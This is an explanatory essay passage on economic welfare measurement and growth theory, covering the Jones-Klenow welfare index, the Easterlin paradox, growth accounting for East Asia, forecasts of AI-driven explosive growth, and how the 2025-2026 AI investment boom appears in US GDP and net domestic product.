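GDP leaves out leisure, length of life and how evenly people share what they produce. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines these with consumption in a single measure of welfare. Jones and Klenow imagined a person who will live in a country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, and who faces its death rates at every age. The country's welfare relative to the United States is the fraction of American consumption that would make life in the United States as attractive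 to that person as life in the other country.

A simplified version of their formula is:

log λ = u × (e − e₀)/e₀ + log(c/c₀) + [v(l) − v(l₀)] − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

λ is relative welfare, and the symbols with a zero are the American values. The first term multiplies the difference in life expectancy, e, by u, the value of an average year of life in the other country. The next two compare average consumption, c, and the value of leisure, v(l). In the last, σ² measures inequality of consumption, which lowers welfare because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. To value years of life, Jones and Klenow assumed that the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old American was worth about $6 million.

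France shows how much these adjustments can matter. In 2005 its GDP per person was 67% of the American level, and the French consumed a smaller share of it. But they lived about three years longer than Americans and worked less, about 535 hours a year per person compared with 877. For France, Jones and Klenow used detailed household surveys rather than the simplified formula. Their adjustments, applied in turn, give the following results.

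| Measure | France relative to the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67% |
| Adjusted for the share of GDP consumed | 58% |
| Also adjusted for longer lives | 67% |
| Also adjusted for more leisure | 73% |
| Also adjusted for more equal consumption | 81% |
| Also adjusted for more equal leisure | 92% |

The adjustments therefore shrink a gap of a third in GDP per person to a gap of 8% in welfare. They can also widen a gap. South Africa had 16% of American GDP per person but only 7% of American welfare, mainly because South Africans died younger and consumption was more unequal.

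Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98, yet the median gap between the two was about 35%. Both are possible because the countries' incomes differ so much. GDP per person in Malawi was just over 1% of the American level, so an error of a third hardly changes the comparison. GDP is therefore a good guide to whether life is better in the United States or Malawi, but a poor one for comparing France with the United States. The GDP gap between two possible futures for the same country may be as small as the gap between France and the United States, while working hours or inequality differ more.

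Jones and Klenow warn in the paper's appendix that the index captures transitions poorly, because it assumes that consumption grows at a common rate and that death rates and leisure at each age stay fixed. If AI quickly cured diseases or replaced most jobs, the index would miss much of the effect on people already alive.

### Does growth make people happier?

Jones and Klenow assume that people benefit from consuming more. Surveys in which people report how their lives are going are less favourable to growth. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that average happiness had shown no clear upward trend since 1946, while incomes had risen a great deal. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so a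 pay rise makes one person happier but has little effect if everyone gets it.

Friedman, in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, concedes that critics who say higher incomes don't make people happier are "mostly right". This doesn't undermine his argument that growth makes people more tolerant, because that argument also depends on people judging their incomes by comparison.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers rejected the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using data from many more countries. They found that doubling income went with a rise in well-being of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, both between people within a country and between countries. If only relative income mattered, the difference between countries should be much smaller. They also found that satisfaction in Japan mostly rose with income in periods when the survey kept the same questions.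 It had seemed flat during decades of rapid growth, but the questions had changed several times. They agreed that Americans had not become happier, and suggested that unequal income growth might be part of the reason.

Easterlin replied that happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a recovery can look like a lasting gain in data covering only a few years. In *The happiness–income paradox revisited* (2010), Easterlin and colleagues compared trends over at least 12 years in 37 countries and found no significant link between growth and happiness. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor reached the same conclusion in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022), using data up to 2019.

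More recent evidence is mixed. Americans' average rating of their lives on the *World Happiness Report*'s 0–10 scale fell from 7.08 in 2010–2012 to 6.72 in 2022–2024, while real GDP per person rose by about a fifth. But ratings rose along with incomes in much of central and eastern Europe. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans, even well above $100,000. However, they compared richer and poorer people, so their result is consistent with both Easterlin's paradox and the opposing view.

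Growth may have improved people's lives even where average happiness scores stayed flat. People may expect more as their society gets richer, so that a score of 7 today describes a better life than a 7 in 1950. Average scores also leave out extra years of life, which are among the clearest gains in richer countries. Still, there is little long-run evidence that growth makes people in rich countries happier.

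### Can evidence from ordinary growth support claims about 15% or 30%?

Nearly all this evidence comes from economies growing by between 1% and 10% a year. The fastest sustained growth, in countries such as Japan, South Korea and China, came largely from adopting technology that richer countries already had. This growth greatly reduced poverty but didn't reliably make people more satisfied. In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), Easterlin and colleagues found that satisfaction fell for about a decade and then partly recovered, even though consumption per person roughly quadrupled. They blamed the fall on the loss of secure jobs and their benefits. Rapid automation could cause similar losses.

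A few countries have grown by more than 30% in a year, mostly after wars or oil discoveries. Equatorial Guinea's economy more than doubled in 1997, and Guyana's grew by over 60% in 2022. Oil can raise GDP without employing many people or changing how most people live, which is why Equatorial Guinea is Pritchett and Lewis's main exception. AI-driven growth may turn out differently, but these cases give no reason to assume that 30% growth helps people ten times as much as 3% growth.

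Very fast growth would also soon take rich countries beyond any income level that economists have studied. After 15 years, a country growing 15% a year would be eight times as rich, and one growing 30% a year would be 51 times as rich. Extending existing patterns to such incomes gives implausible answers. Angus Deaton's *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* (2008) implies that average life ratings are about 0.6 points higher in a country with twice the income. If that held for the United States, 15 years of 30% growth would raise the average rating from 6.7 to about 10, so nearly every American would be living the best life they could imagine.

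The case for very fast growth is much stronger in poor countries than in the United States, because rich countries already show what higher incomes can bring. A country with $6,450 a person would take about 25 years to reach $27,000 if GDP per person grew by 6% a year, but only five and a half years at 30%. Health and schooling could lag behind income, though, because building hospitals and training teachers might take longer than five and a half years.

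## Does it matter whether growth comes from more inputs or from efficiency?

A country can produce more by using more machines and labour, or by getting more out of those it already has. GDP counts the extra output the same way in both cases, but the two can affect people very differently. Building more machines means consuming less in the meantime, and working longer hours means having less free time. A better method can raise output without either sacrifice. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much each source contributes to growth.

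### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. The usual one is:

Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

Y is output, K is capital such as machines, buildings and software, and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined capital and labour. The exponent a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1/3, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same.

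Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Comparing one year with the next then gives:

output growth = TFP growth + a × capital growth + (1 − a) × labour growth

If firms compete and pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, a equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The rest, 1 − a, is the labour share, which goes to workers. Statisticians can then measure everything in the equation except TFP growth, which they calculate as the remainder. Suppose that output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and that workers receive two-thirds of income. Input growth accounts for (1/3 × 4%) + (2/3 × 1%), or two percentage points, so TFP growth is 1%.

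Robert Solow introduced this method in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Between 1909 and 1949, American output per hour of work roughly doubled. Solow attributed one-eighth of the increase to extra capital and the rest to "technical change", his term for anything that let the same inputs produce more, including a better-educated workforce. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large leftover a year before Solow, called it "a measure of our ignorance". Later researchers counted education as part of labour input, which made the leftover smaller.

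### Did East Asia grow by adding inputs?

The same method produced a very different result for East Asia. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast after the 1960s that most economists assumed their productivity was also rising unusually fast. Young (1994) tested this assumption in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, using census and investment records. Young adjusted the number of workers for their hours, age, sex and education, so a better-educated workforce counted as more labour input.

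| Economy | Output growth | Capital growth | Labour growth | Labour share | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 63% | 2.3% |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 47% | −0.3% |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 10.4% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 68% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 9.1% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 71% | 1.9% |

All the figures are yearly averages, and those for South Korea and Taiwan exclude agriculture. In Singapore, growth in capital and labour accounts for (0.53 × 11.5%) + (0.47 × 5.7%), or 8.8% a year. Output grew by slightly less than that, so TFP fell. The other three had respectable but not exceptional TFP growth. TFP had grown by 1.4% a year in the United States between 1947 and 1973, and by 4.1% a year in Japan between 1952 and 1973.

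Paul Krugman brought these findings to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, published in Foreign Affairs, which compared East Asia with the Soviet Union. Soviet growth had once alarmed the West, but it depended on ever more workers and machines, and it faded. *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*, published in The National Interest, summarizes Krugman's view that Asian growth was the "result of perspiration, not inspiration". Singapore had raised the share of its population in work from 27% to 51%, which it could not do again. It had also raised investment from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, leaving much less of its output for people to consume.

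Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, challenged the result for Singapore by using the prices of labor and capital instead of their quantities. All output becomes income for either workers or owners of capital, so if TFP rises, wages or the return on capital must rise too. TFP growth should equal the growth of wages and of the return on capital, weighted by their income shares. If Singapore had grown only by adding capital, the return on capital should have fallen. But it stayed roughly constant, which implied TFP growth more than two percentage points a year higher than Young's figure. The difference was one point for Taiwan, while the two methods gave similar estimates for South Korea and Hong Kong.

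The dispute is partly about whether Singapore met the methods' assumptions. Both methods assume that what an input earns reflects what it adds to output. Fernald and Neiman found that capital subsidies, unequal tax treatment and pure profits played an important role in Singapore, and each of these makes earnings diverge from that contribution.

Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, disputes what the figures mean, arguing that East Asian TFP growth was not low if properly interpreted. One general reason for caution is that growth accounting doesn't identify causes. A better technology makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them. Suppose TFP grows by 1% a year, the number of workers stays the same and firms invest enough for capital to keep pace with output. If a is 1/3, output then grows by 1.5% a year. Growth accounting attributes a third of that growth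 to capital, even though firms would not have kept adding capital at that rate without the better technology.

Singapore's GDP per person has since overtaken that of the United States, so growth through added inputs can make a country rich. But Singapore's households benefited less than GDP suggests. Household consumption is only about a third of GDP there, compared with about two-thirds in the United States.

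### TFP absorbs measurement errors

Because TFP growth is a leftover, any mistake in measuring output or inputs ends up in it. If statisticians overstate output growth by one percentage point, they overstate TFP growth by the same amount. If they miss some of the growth in capital, they also overstate TFP growth. Such errors matter far more for TFP than for GDP, because TFP growth is usually much smaller.

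Young's study contains several examples. Taiwan's statisticians assumed that civil servants were becoming more productive, whereas most countries assume no change. Replacing their assumption with the usual one lowered the estimate of Taiwan's TFP growth from 2.4% to 1.9%. An earlier study had found TFP growth of 6.1% a year in South Korean manufacturing, but its output figures grew 3.5 percentage points a year faster than those in the national accounts. In Singapore, statisticians had not removed price changes from at least 40% of the manufacturing output index.

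TFP also combines very different things, even when measured accurately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that TFP doesn't distinguish new technology from better institutions, or from anything else that affects how efficiently an economy uses its inputs. A rise in TFP after firms adopt AI would therefore not prove that AI caused it.

### Where AI fits

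AI can raise growth both by adding inputs and by making the economy more efficient. Data centres are capital, and the AI workers that run in them are in effect capital too, because a firm that wants twice as many copies of an AI system needs roughly twice as many chips. If researchers find a way to run the same system on half the chips, or if AI discovers a cheaper way to make steel, the economy gets more output from its inputs and total factor productivity (TFP) rises.

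Better chips are hard to classify as either more inputs or greater efficiency. If a new chip is twice as fast as an old one and statisticians count it as two old chips, the improvement counts as total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the industry that makes chips, but as extra capital in the industries that use them. Automation is also hard to classify, because a firm that replaces a worker with a machine changes its inputs and may also lower its costs.

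Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how much past TFP growth came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of TFP growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is preliminary, and they had to use ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated each year.

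### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add at most about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that become cheaper by the average cost saving, which, by a standard result, equals the gain in TFP when changes are small.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would be profitable within ten years for 23% of such tasks, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments, in which people used AI for writing and customer support, gave an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. The result is:

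4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year

The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

By late 2026, advances in AI had made three of these four inputs out of date. The fourth, labour's share of costs, doesn't depend on what AI can do. The 19.9% figure is based on what language models could do in early 2023, when they could help with many software and research tasks that AI agents now complete alone. The 23% figure comes from vision systems that a firm had to adapt to each task, whereas one general-purpose model can now serve millions of customers. The 27% saving comes from experiments that gave workers an AI assistant. The saving can be much larger when an agent does the whole job, although someone may still have to check the result.

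Small changes in these inputs have a large effect because the formula multiplies them. If AI affected half of all tasks, automation were profitable for half of those, and the labour saving were 50%, the formula would give a TFP gain of 6.7% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. These values are only illustrative, but Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a similar gain of 0.7 points a year.

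Even that would be far from explosive growth. But the formula assumes that AI only lowers the cost of existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, and Acemoglu made a separate calculation for products that harm their users. It also becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. Even if AI becomes more capable, firms may adopt it slowly, in which case Acemoglu's figure could still be close to the truth. A gain of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect, given how far measurement errors can move TFP.

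### Growth of 15% by saving or by efficiency

If AI could do every job, adding capital might be enough for explosive growth even if TFP never rose. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, modelled an economy that invests in both ordinary capital and AI workers while technology stays fixed. They calculated that output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output invested. Using 2023 chip prices and a common estimate of the human brain's computation, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that estimate, explosive growth becomes unlikely at those prices.

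A simpler model shows what such growth could cost people. Once machines do all the work, labour drops out of the production function, and if doubling the machines doubles output, the function becomes:

Y = B × K

K now includes robots and AI workers, and B is the output each unit of capital produces in a year. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sB − d. With B = 1/3, d = 5% and s = 25%, growth is (0.25 × 1/3) − 0.05, or 3.3% a year.

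The economy could reach 15% growth in two ways. People could save 60% of output instead of 25%, since (0.60 × 1/3) − 0.05 = 0.15. Or better technology could raise B from 1/3 to 0.8, since (0.25 × 0.8) − 0.05 = 0.15. The table compares consumption in each case, assuming that initial output would be 100 without either change and that growth compounds continuously.

| | Consumption at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
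|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 3.3% growth | 75 | 89 | 105 | 146 |
| More saving, 15% growth | 40 | 85 | 179 | 803 |
| Better technology, 15% growth | 180 | 381 | 807 | 3,615 |

With more saving, consumption immediately falls from 75% to 40% of output. It takes about 5.4 years to get back to where it would have been, and about 9.4 years for the later gains to make up for the earlier losses, so anyone who dies before then loses overall. With better technology, nobody has to consume less, because the same machines produce 2.4 times as much from the first day. Consumption is always 4.5 times as high as it would be with more saving. In practice B would probably rise gradually, so these gains would take longer to arrive.

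GDP grows by 15% a year in both cases, but one leaves people far better off than the other. If owners reinvested everything, the economy would grow by 28% a year while nobody consumed anything. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that profits would collapse if owners kept building machines without enough consumers to buy the output. Owners would probably stop investing long before they reached that extreme.

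Some forecasts of fast growth depend on very high investment. Potlogea and Ho report that in Epoch AI's model, which includes no TFP growth, the recommended spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. They note that actual investment was far lower and say they cannot fully explain the difference. In the model, giving up that much consumption is worthwhile because full automation soon makes people much richer. If automation took longer than expected, people would have given it up for a much smaller gain.

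How quickly machines wear out also matters, because GDP includes machines that only replace old ones. If AI chips became obsolete so fast that the depreciation rate d was 20%, saving 60% of output would keep the amount of capital constant. Growth would be zero, and people would consume only 40% of output.

Growth through AI workers has one advantage over the growth that Krugman criticised, which is that people don't have to give up free time for it. Part of Singapore's extra output came from people who had previously been at home or at school and who had less time for other things once they started working. Copying an AI worker takes chips and electricity instead.

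### How growth could keep accelerating

In the Y = BK economy, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates only if B keeps rising, which is why many forecasts of explosive growth, including Davidson's for Open Philanthropy, rely on the feedback loop between output and automated research. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this loop to speed up:

β + r > 1

Here β measures how much output rises when the economy adds capital, including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. The term r measures how much TFP eventually rises when the economy does more research. Research becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Data on American research suggest that r is about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25%.

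Suppose that β is 1 and an economy doubles both its capital and its research. The extra capital doubles output, and the extra TFP raises it by another 25%, to about 2.5 times its original level. The economy can then more than double its inputs again, so each round of growth is faster than the last. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. The condition doesn't hold today because people cannot use the extra output to build more human workers.

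AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field helps research in others. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a "singularity" within six years, meaning the model's output became infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

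Other models of the same loop give very different results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how a shortage of human researchers, computing power or data could break the loop, although a richer economy could buy more computing power and data. In the Anthropic model by Korinek and colleagues, physical tasks slow research so much that faster innovation adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. They call this estimate a likely lower bound.

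### Does research get harder too quickly?

The Foundation for American Innovation considers falling research productivity a severe problem for these forecasts. It cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which found that progress per American researcher halves every 13 years. The United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

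Erdil and Besiroglu already allowed for this, since their estimate of r comes from the same study. If AI let research effort double every year instead of every 13 years, it could more than make up for the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. The better objection is that r may not stay at 0.32. The Foundation for American Innovation expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, partly because ideas in one industry often don't help another. Nobody has measured what happens to r when research effort grows a thousandfold, so the historical figure is weak evidence for either side.

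The Foundation also objects that these models are fragile. In the Y = BK economy, doubling capital has to double output exactly. If it falls even slightly short, growth without new technology eventually fades. Such a shortfall matters less over a few decades than in the very long run. If doubling capital raised output by 87% instead of 100%, an economy that started at 15% growth and saved 60% of its output would still be growing by about 11% after its capital had increased tenfold.

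### Physical limits and unautomated tasks

Land, energy and materials must limit growth eventually, but growth might become explosive first. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They estimate that the world economy could become about a hundred times larger even without using resources more efficiently. At 30% growth it would reach that size in less than 18 years, so physical limits would allow explosive growth only for a short period. Approaching the limit on land would also mean building over most habitable land, which few people would want.

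The speed of construction could be a more immediate limit. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They think AI could help double that 15% rate. But China was able to adopt existing technology, while an economy growing by 30% a year would have to build many things for the first time.

Tasks that AI cannot do may slow growth even more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares tasks to links in a chain, where output depends on the weakest link. A computer can solve equations almost instantly, but if a person still has to decide which equations to solve, the work can go only as fast as that person decides. Large gains therefore come only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links.

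Jones and Tonetti simulated how long this might take. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but output doesn't become infinite until around 2060. That is decades later than in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that software research is already fully automated at the start. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

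Partial automation could still bring a period of very fast growth. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks almost without limit and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Under quite pessimistic assumptions about how much the remaining tasks limit total output, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that output would become about 32 times larger. If that increase took ten years, growth would average 41% a year and then stop; over 80 years, it would average only 4.4%.

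Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. They disagree mostly about how far models that fit past growth will still apply once AI can do most work, and data on past growth can't settle that question.

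### Taking efficiency as free time

People can use higher efficiency to work less instead of producing more. Suppose TFP grows by 2% a year, capital stays constant and the labour share is two-thirds. Total hours of work could then fall by 3% a year without any change in output, because 2% − (2/3 × 3%) = 0. After ten years, a 40-hour week would be about 30 hours long.

GDP growth over that decade would be zero, although people would consume as much as before and have ten more free hours a week. TFP would show the improvement, but not who benefited from it. Total hours would fall just as much if a quarter of workers lost their jobs while the rest still worked 40 hours a week, and neither GDP nor TFP would show the difference.

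## How does the AI boom of 2025 and 2026 appear in GDP?

So far, the AI boom appears in US GDP mainly as spending on data centres and software. Companies are adding machines very quickly, but economists still struggle to find the efficiency gains that would raise total factor productivity (TFP). The spending also adds less to GDP than its size suggests, because the United States imports most of the hardware.

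### Following one purchase through the accounts

Suppose an American cloud company spends $100 billion on AI chips, $80 billion of it on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $80 billion, and GDP rises by $20 billion, which is the value of the chips that domestic firms made.

The formula C + I + G + X − M subtracts imports to remove the foreign chips that the investment figure included, not because imports reduce output. If the company had cancelled the foreign part of its order, investment and imports would both have been $80 billion lower, and GDP would have been the same.

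Subtracting imports gives the right GDP figure only if statisticians record both the imports and the investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, warns that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of investment. If they missed $40 billion of the investment in this example but counted all the imports, GDP would appear to fall by $20 billion. The paper adds that the accounts may miss some of the income that American chip designers such as Nvidia earn on hardware made abroad. Either error would make US GDP look too small.

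The $80 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the chips, so gross world product rises by the full $100 billion. A forecast of gross world product therefore captures more of the boom than a forecast of US GDP.

### When companies buy AI services

Chips count as investment because a company keeps them for years. How a subscription to an AI service affects GDP depends on who buys it. Carpinelli and colleagues list four kinds of buyer whose purchases add to GDP directly: a household that pays for ChatGPT (consumption), a defence department that runs models on a commercial cloud (government spending), a foreign firm that uses an American data centre (exports), and an AI company that rents computing power to train a new model (investment in research).

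Most businesses buy AI services as intermediate inputs. If a law firm spends $1 million a year on an AI service and its sales stay the same, $1 million of value added moves from the law firm to the AI company. GDP doesn't change, even if the lawyers finish their work in half the time. GDP rises only if the firm takes on more work, or if lawyers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

How much AI services add to GDP therefore depends on how sales divide between these two groups, and nobody has good data on the split. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of sales goes to final users. They calculate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. Since a data centre could earn back its cost in roughly a year, they expect AI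 services to add about as much to GDP each year as the investment itself.

That estimate is probably too high. It uses advertised prices from October 2025, and large customers negotiate discounts. Much of the rent also comes from AI companies that sell services to other businesses, so the computing power is an input to services that are themselves business inputs.

### How much has AI investment added to US growth?

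The US accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*), so economists add up the categories that contain a lot of it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, combines software, data centres, power facilities and computers. It multiplies each category's share of GDP by its real growth, much as the chain-weighting formula does. It then subtracts the effect of net computer imports, which it scales down because some of the computers go to households.

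The result is rough because it includes office software and power equipment unrelated to AI and leaves out the networking equipment in data centres.

According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the Fed economists found that these categories added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61 points. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth. The table compares these figures with other estimates, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in O'Trakoun's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (2026).

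| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | Over 1 point | About 0.3 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Second quarter of 2025 | – | 0.6 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Third quarter of 2025 | – | 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
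| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

Imports also explain much of the gap between two widely quoted claims about 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution over the whole year at "basically zero". Furman doesn't subtract imports, but Goldman does. Carpinelli and colleagues also subtract them and arrive at about 20% of growth over the first nine months.

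AI's share of growth can also be large because total growth is small. US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6%. One percentage point from AI would be over 60% of growth in that half-year, but a third of growth in a year when the economy grew by 3%.

In November 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI spending would rise from an annual rate of over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of the US economy, at the end of 2027. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), the bank expects this increase to add only 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2027, or 0.6 points with semiconductor investment included. Goldman thinks the official investment figures undercount semiconductors, so AI's contribution to growth in published GDP may be closer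 to 0.2 points.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending reached $1.4 trillion and stayed there, GDP would remain higher than before the boom (a level effect), but the spending would add nothing more to growth. Any lasting rise in growth would have to come from how people use the data centres.

### What would have happened without the boom?

These estimates show how much of measured growth came from certain kinds of spending. They don't show how much slower the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the same workers and money would have gone to other projects.

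In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, its fastest in a year, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4%. But home building fell at a rate of 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this decline to competition from data centres. To the extent that builders moved from houses to data centres, the AI boom changed what the country produced without raising the total.

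Other effects work in the opposite direction. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* mentions consumption driven by rising wealth, which an estimate based on investment leaves out. If people spend more because their AI shares have gone up, the boom raises GDP by more than the figures in the table show.

### Has AI raised productivity yet?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues provide the most thorough recent review of the US evidence. They find that investment in data centres has risen sharply and that people and firms are adopting AI quickly, though most firms still use it little or not at all. The companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. But gross output includes sales to other businesses, so it overstates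 what these companies add to GDP.

Demand from data centres has also pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Carollo and colleagues conclude that these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Some of the growth in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices and adds nothing to real GDP.

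They conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They completed most of this analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect how firms have used the stronger models released since.

Soto and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing industries. If AI were raising productivity, output per hour should accelerate first in the industries most exposed to it, such as information, finance and professional services. Productivity has grown faster in these industries than elsewhere, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady, with little sign of a change since AI arrived.

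A small effect is unsurprising given how little people were using AI at work. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (The Economist, February 2026) reports that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Reviews of workplace studies find that AI typically makes people 15% to 30% more productive when they use it. Multiplying the 1.6 percentage point rise by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points of extra productivity growth, close to the magazine's estimate of 0.25 to 0.5.

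The magazine considers even this figure too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. But the data on hours are from before AI agents could do many long tasks alone, so the same calculation for late 2026 might give a larger figure.

### Subtracting the capital that wears out

Net domestic product (NDP) equals GDP minus depreciation, the value that buildings, equipment and software lose during the year through wear or obsolescence. NDP is closer than GDP to what a country could consume each year without running down its capital.

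Depreciation matters more for AI than for most investment because chips lose their value quickly. Suppose one company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, another buys $100 billion of buildings that last forty, and each investment adds $30 billion a year to GDP. If both lose value at a steady rate, the chips lose $20 billion a year and the buildings lose $2.5 billion.

| | Chips | Buildings |
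|---|---|---|
| Added to GDP each year | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Depreciation each year | $20 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Added to NDP each year | $10 billion | $27.5 billion |

The two investments add the same amount to GDP, but the buildings add almost three times as much to NDP as the chips do. If the chips lasted only three years, they would lose $33.3 billion in value a year and reduce NDP.

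Imports make the contrast sharper. If $80 billion of the chips were imported, buying them all would add only $20 billion to GDP, and using them for five years would add another $150 billion. GDP would rise by $170 billion in total, but NDP would rise by only $70 billion, because the full $100 billion of chips, including the imported ones, would have worn out.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to raise net income much less than gross income over the long run, because owners must keep replacing the hardware. They estimate that servers make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. If servers last five years, their depreciation alone would equal about 13% of the original investment each year. The gap between gross and net income depends on how long chips stay useful. Better models may soon make them obsolete, but owners can also move older chips to less demanding work.

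The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules gives more prominence to net measures such as net domestic product (NDP). It also recommends subtracting the depletion of natural resources from these measures, so a country that sells its oil would no longer appear to gain the oil's full value. GDP remains the headline figure in most countries, partly because depreciation is hard to estimate. Statisticians have to assume how long each kind of asset lasts, and they have little experience with AI chips.

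### Why productivity gains may come late

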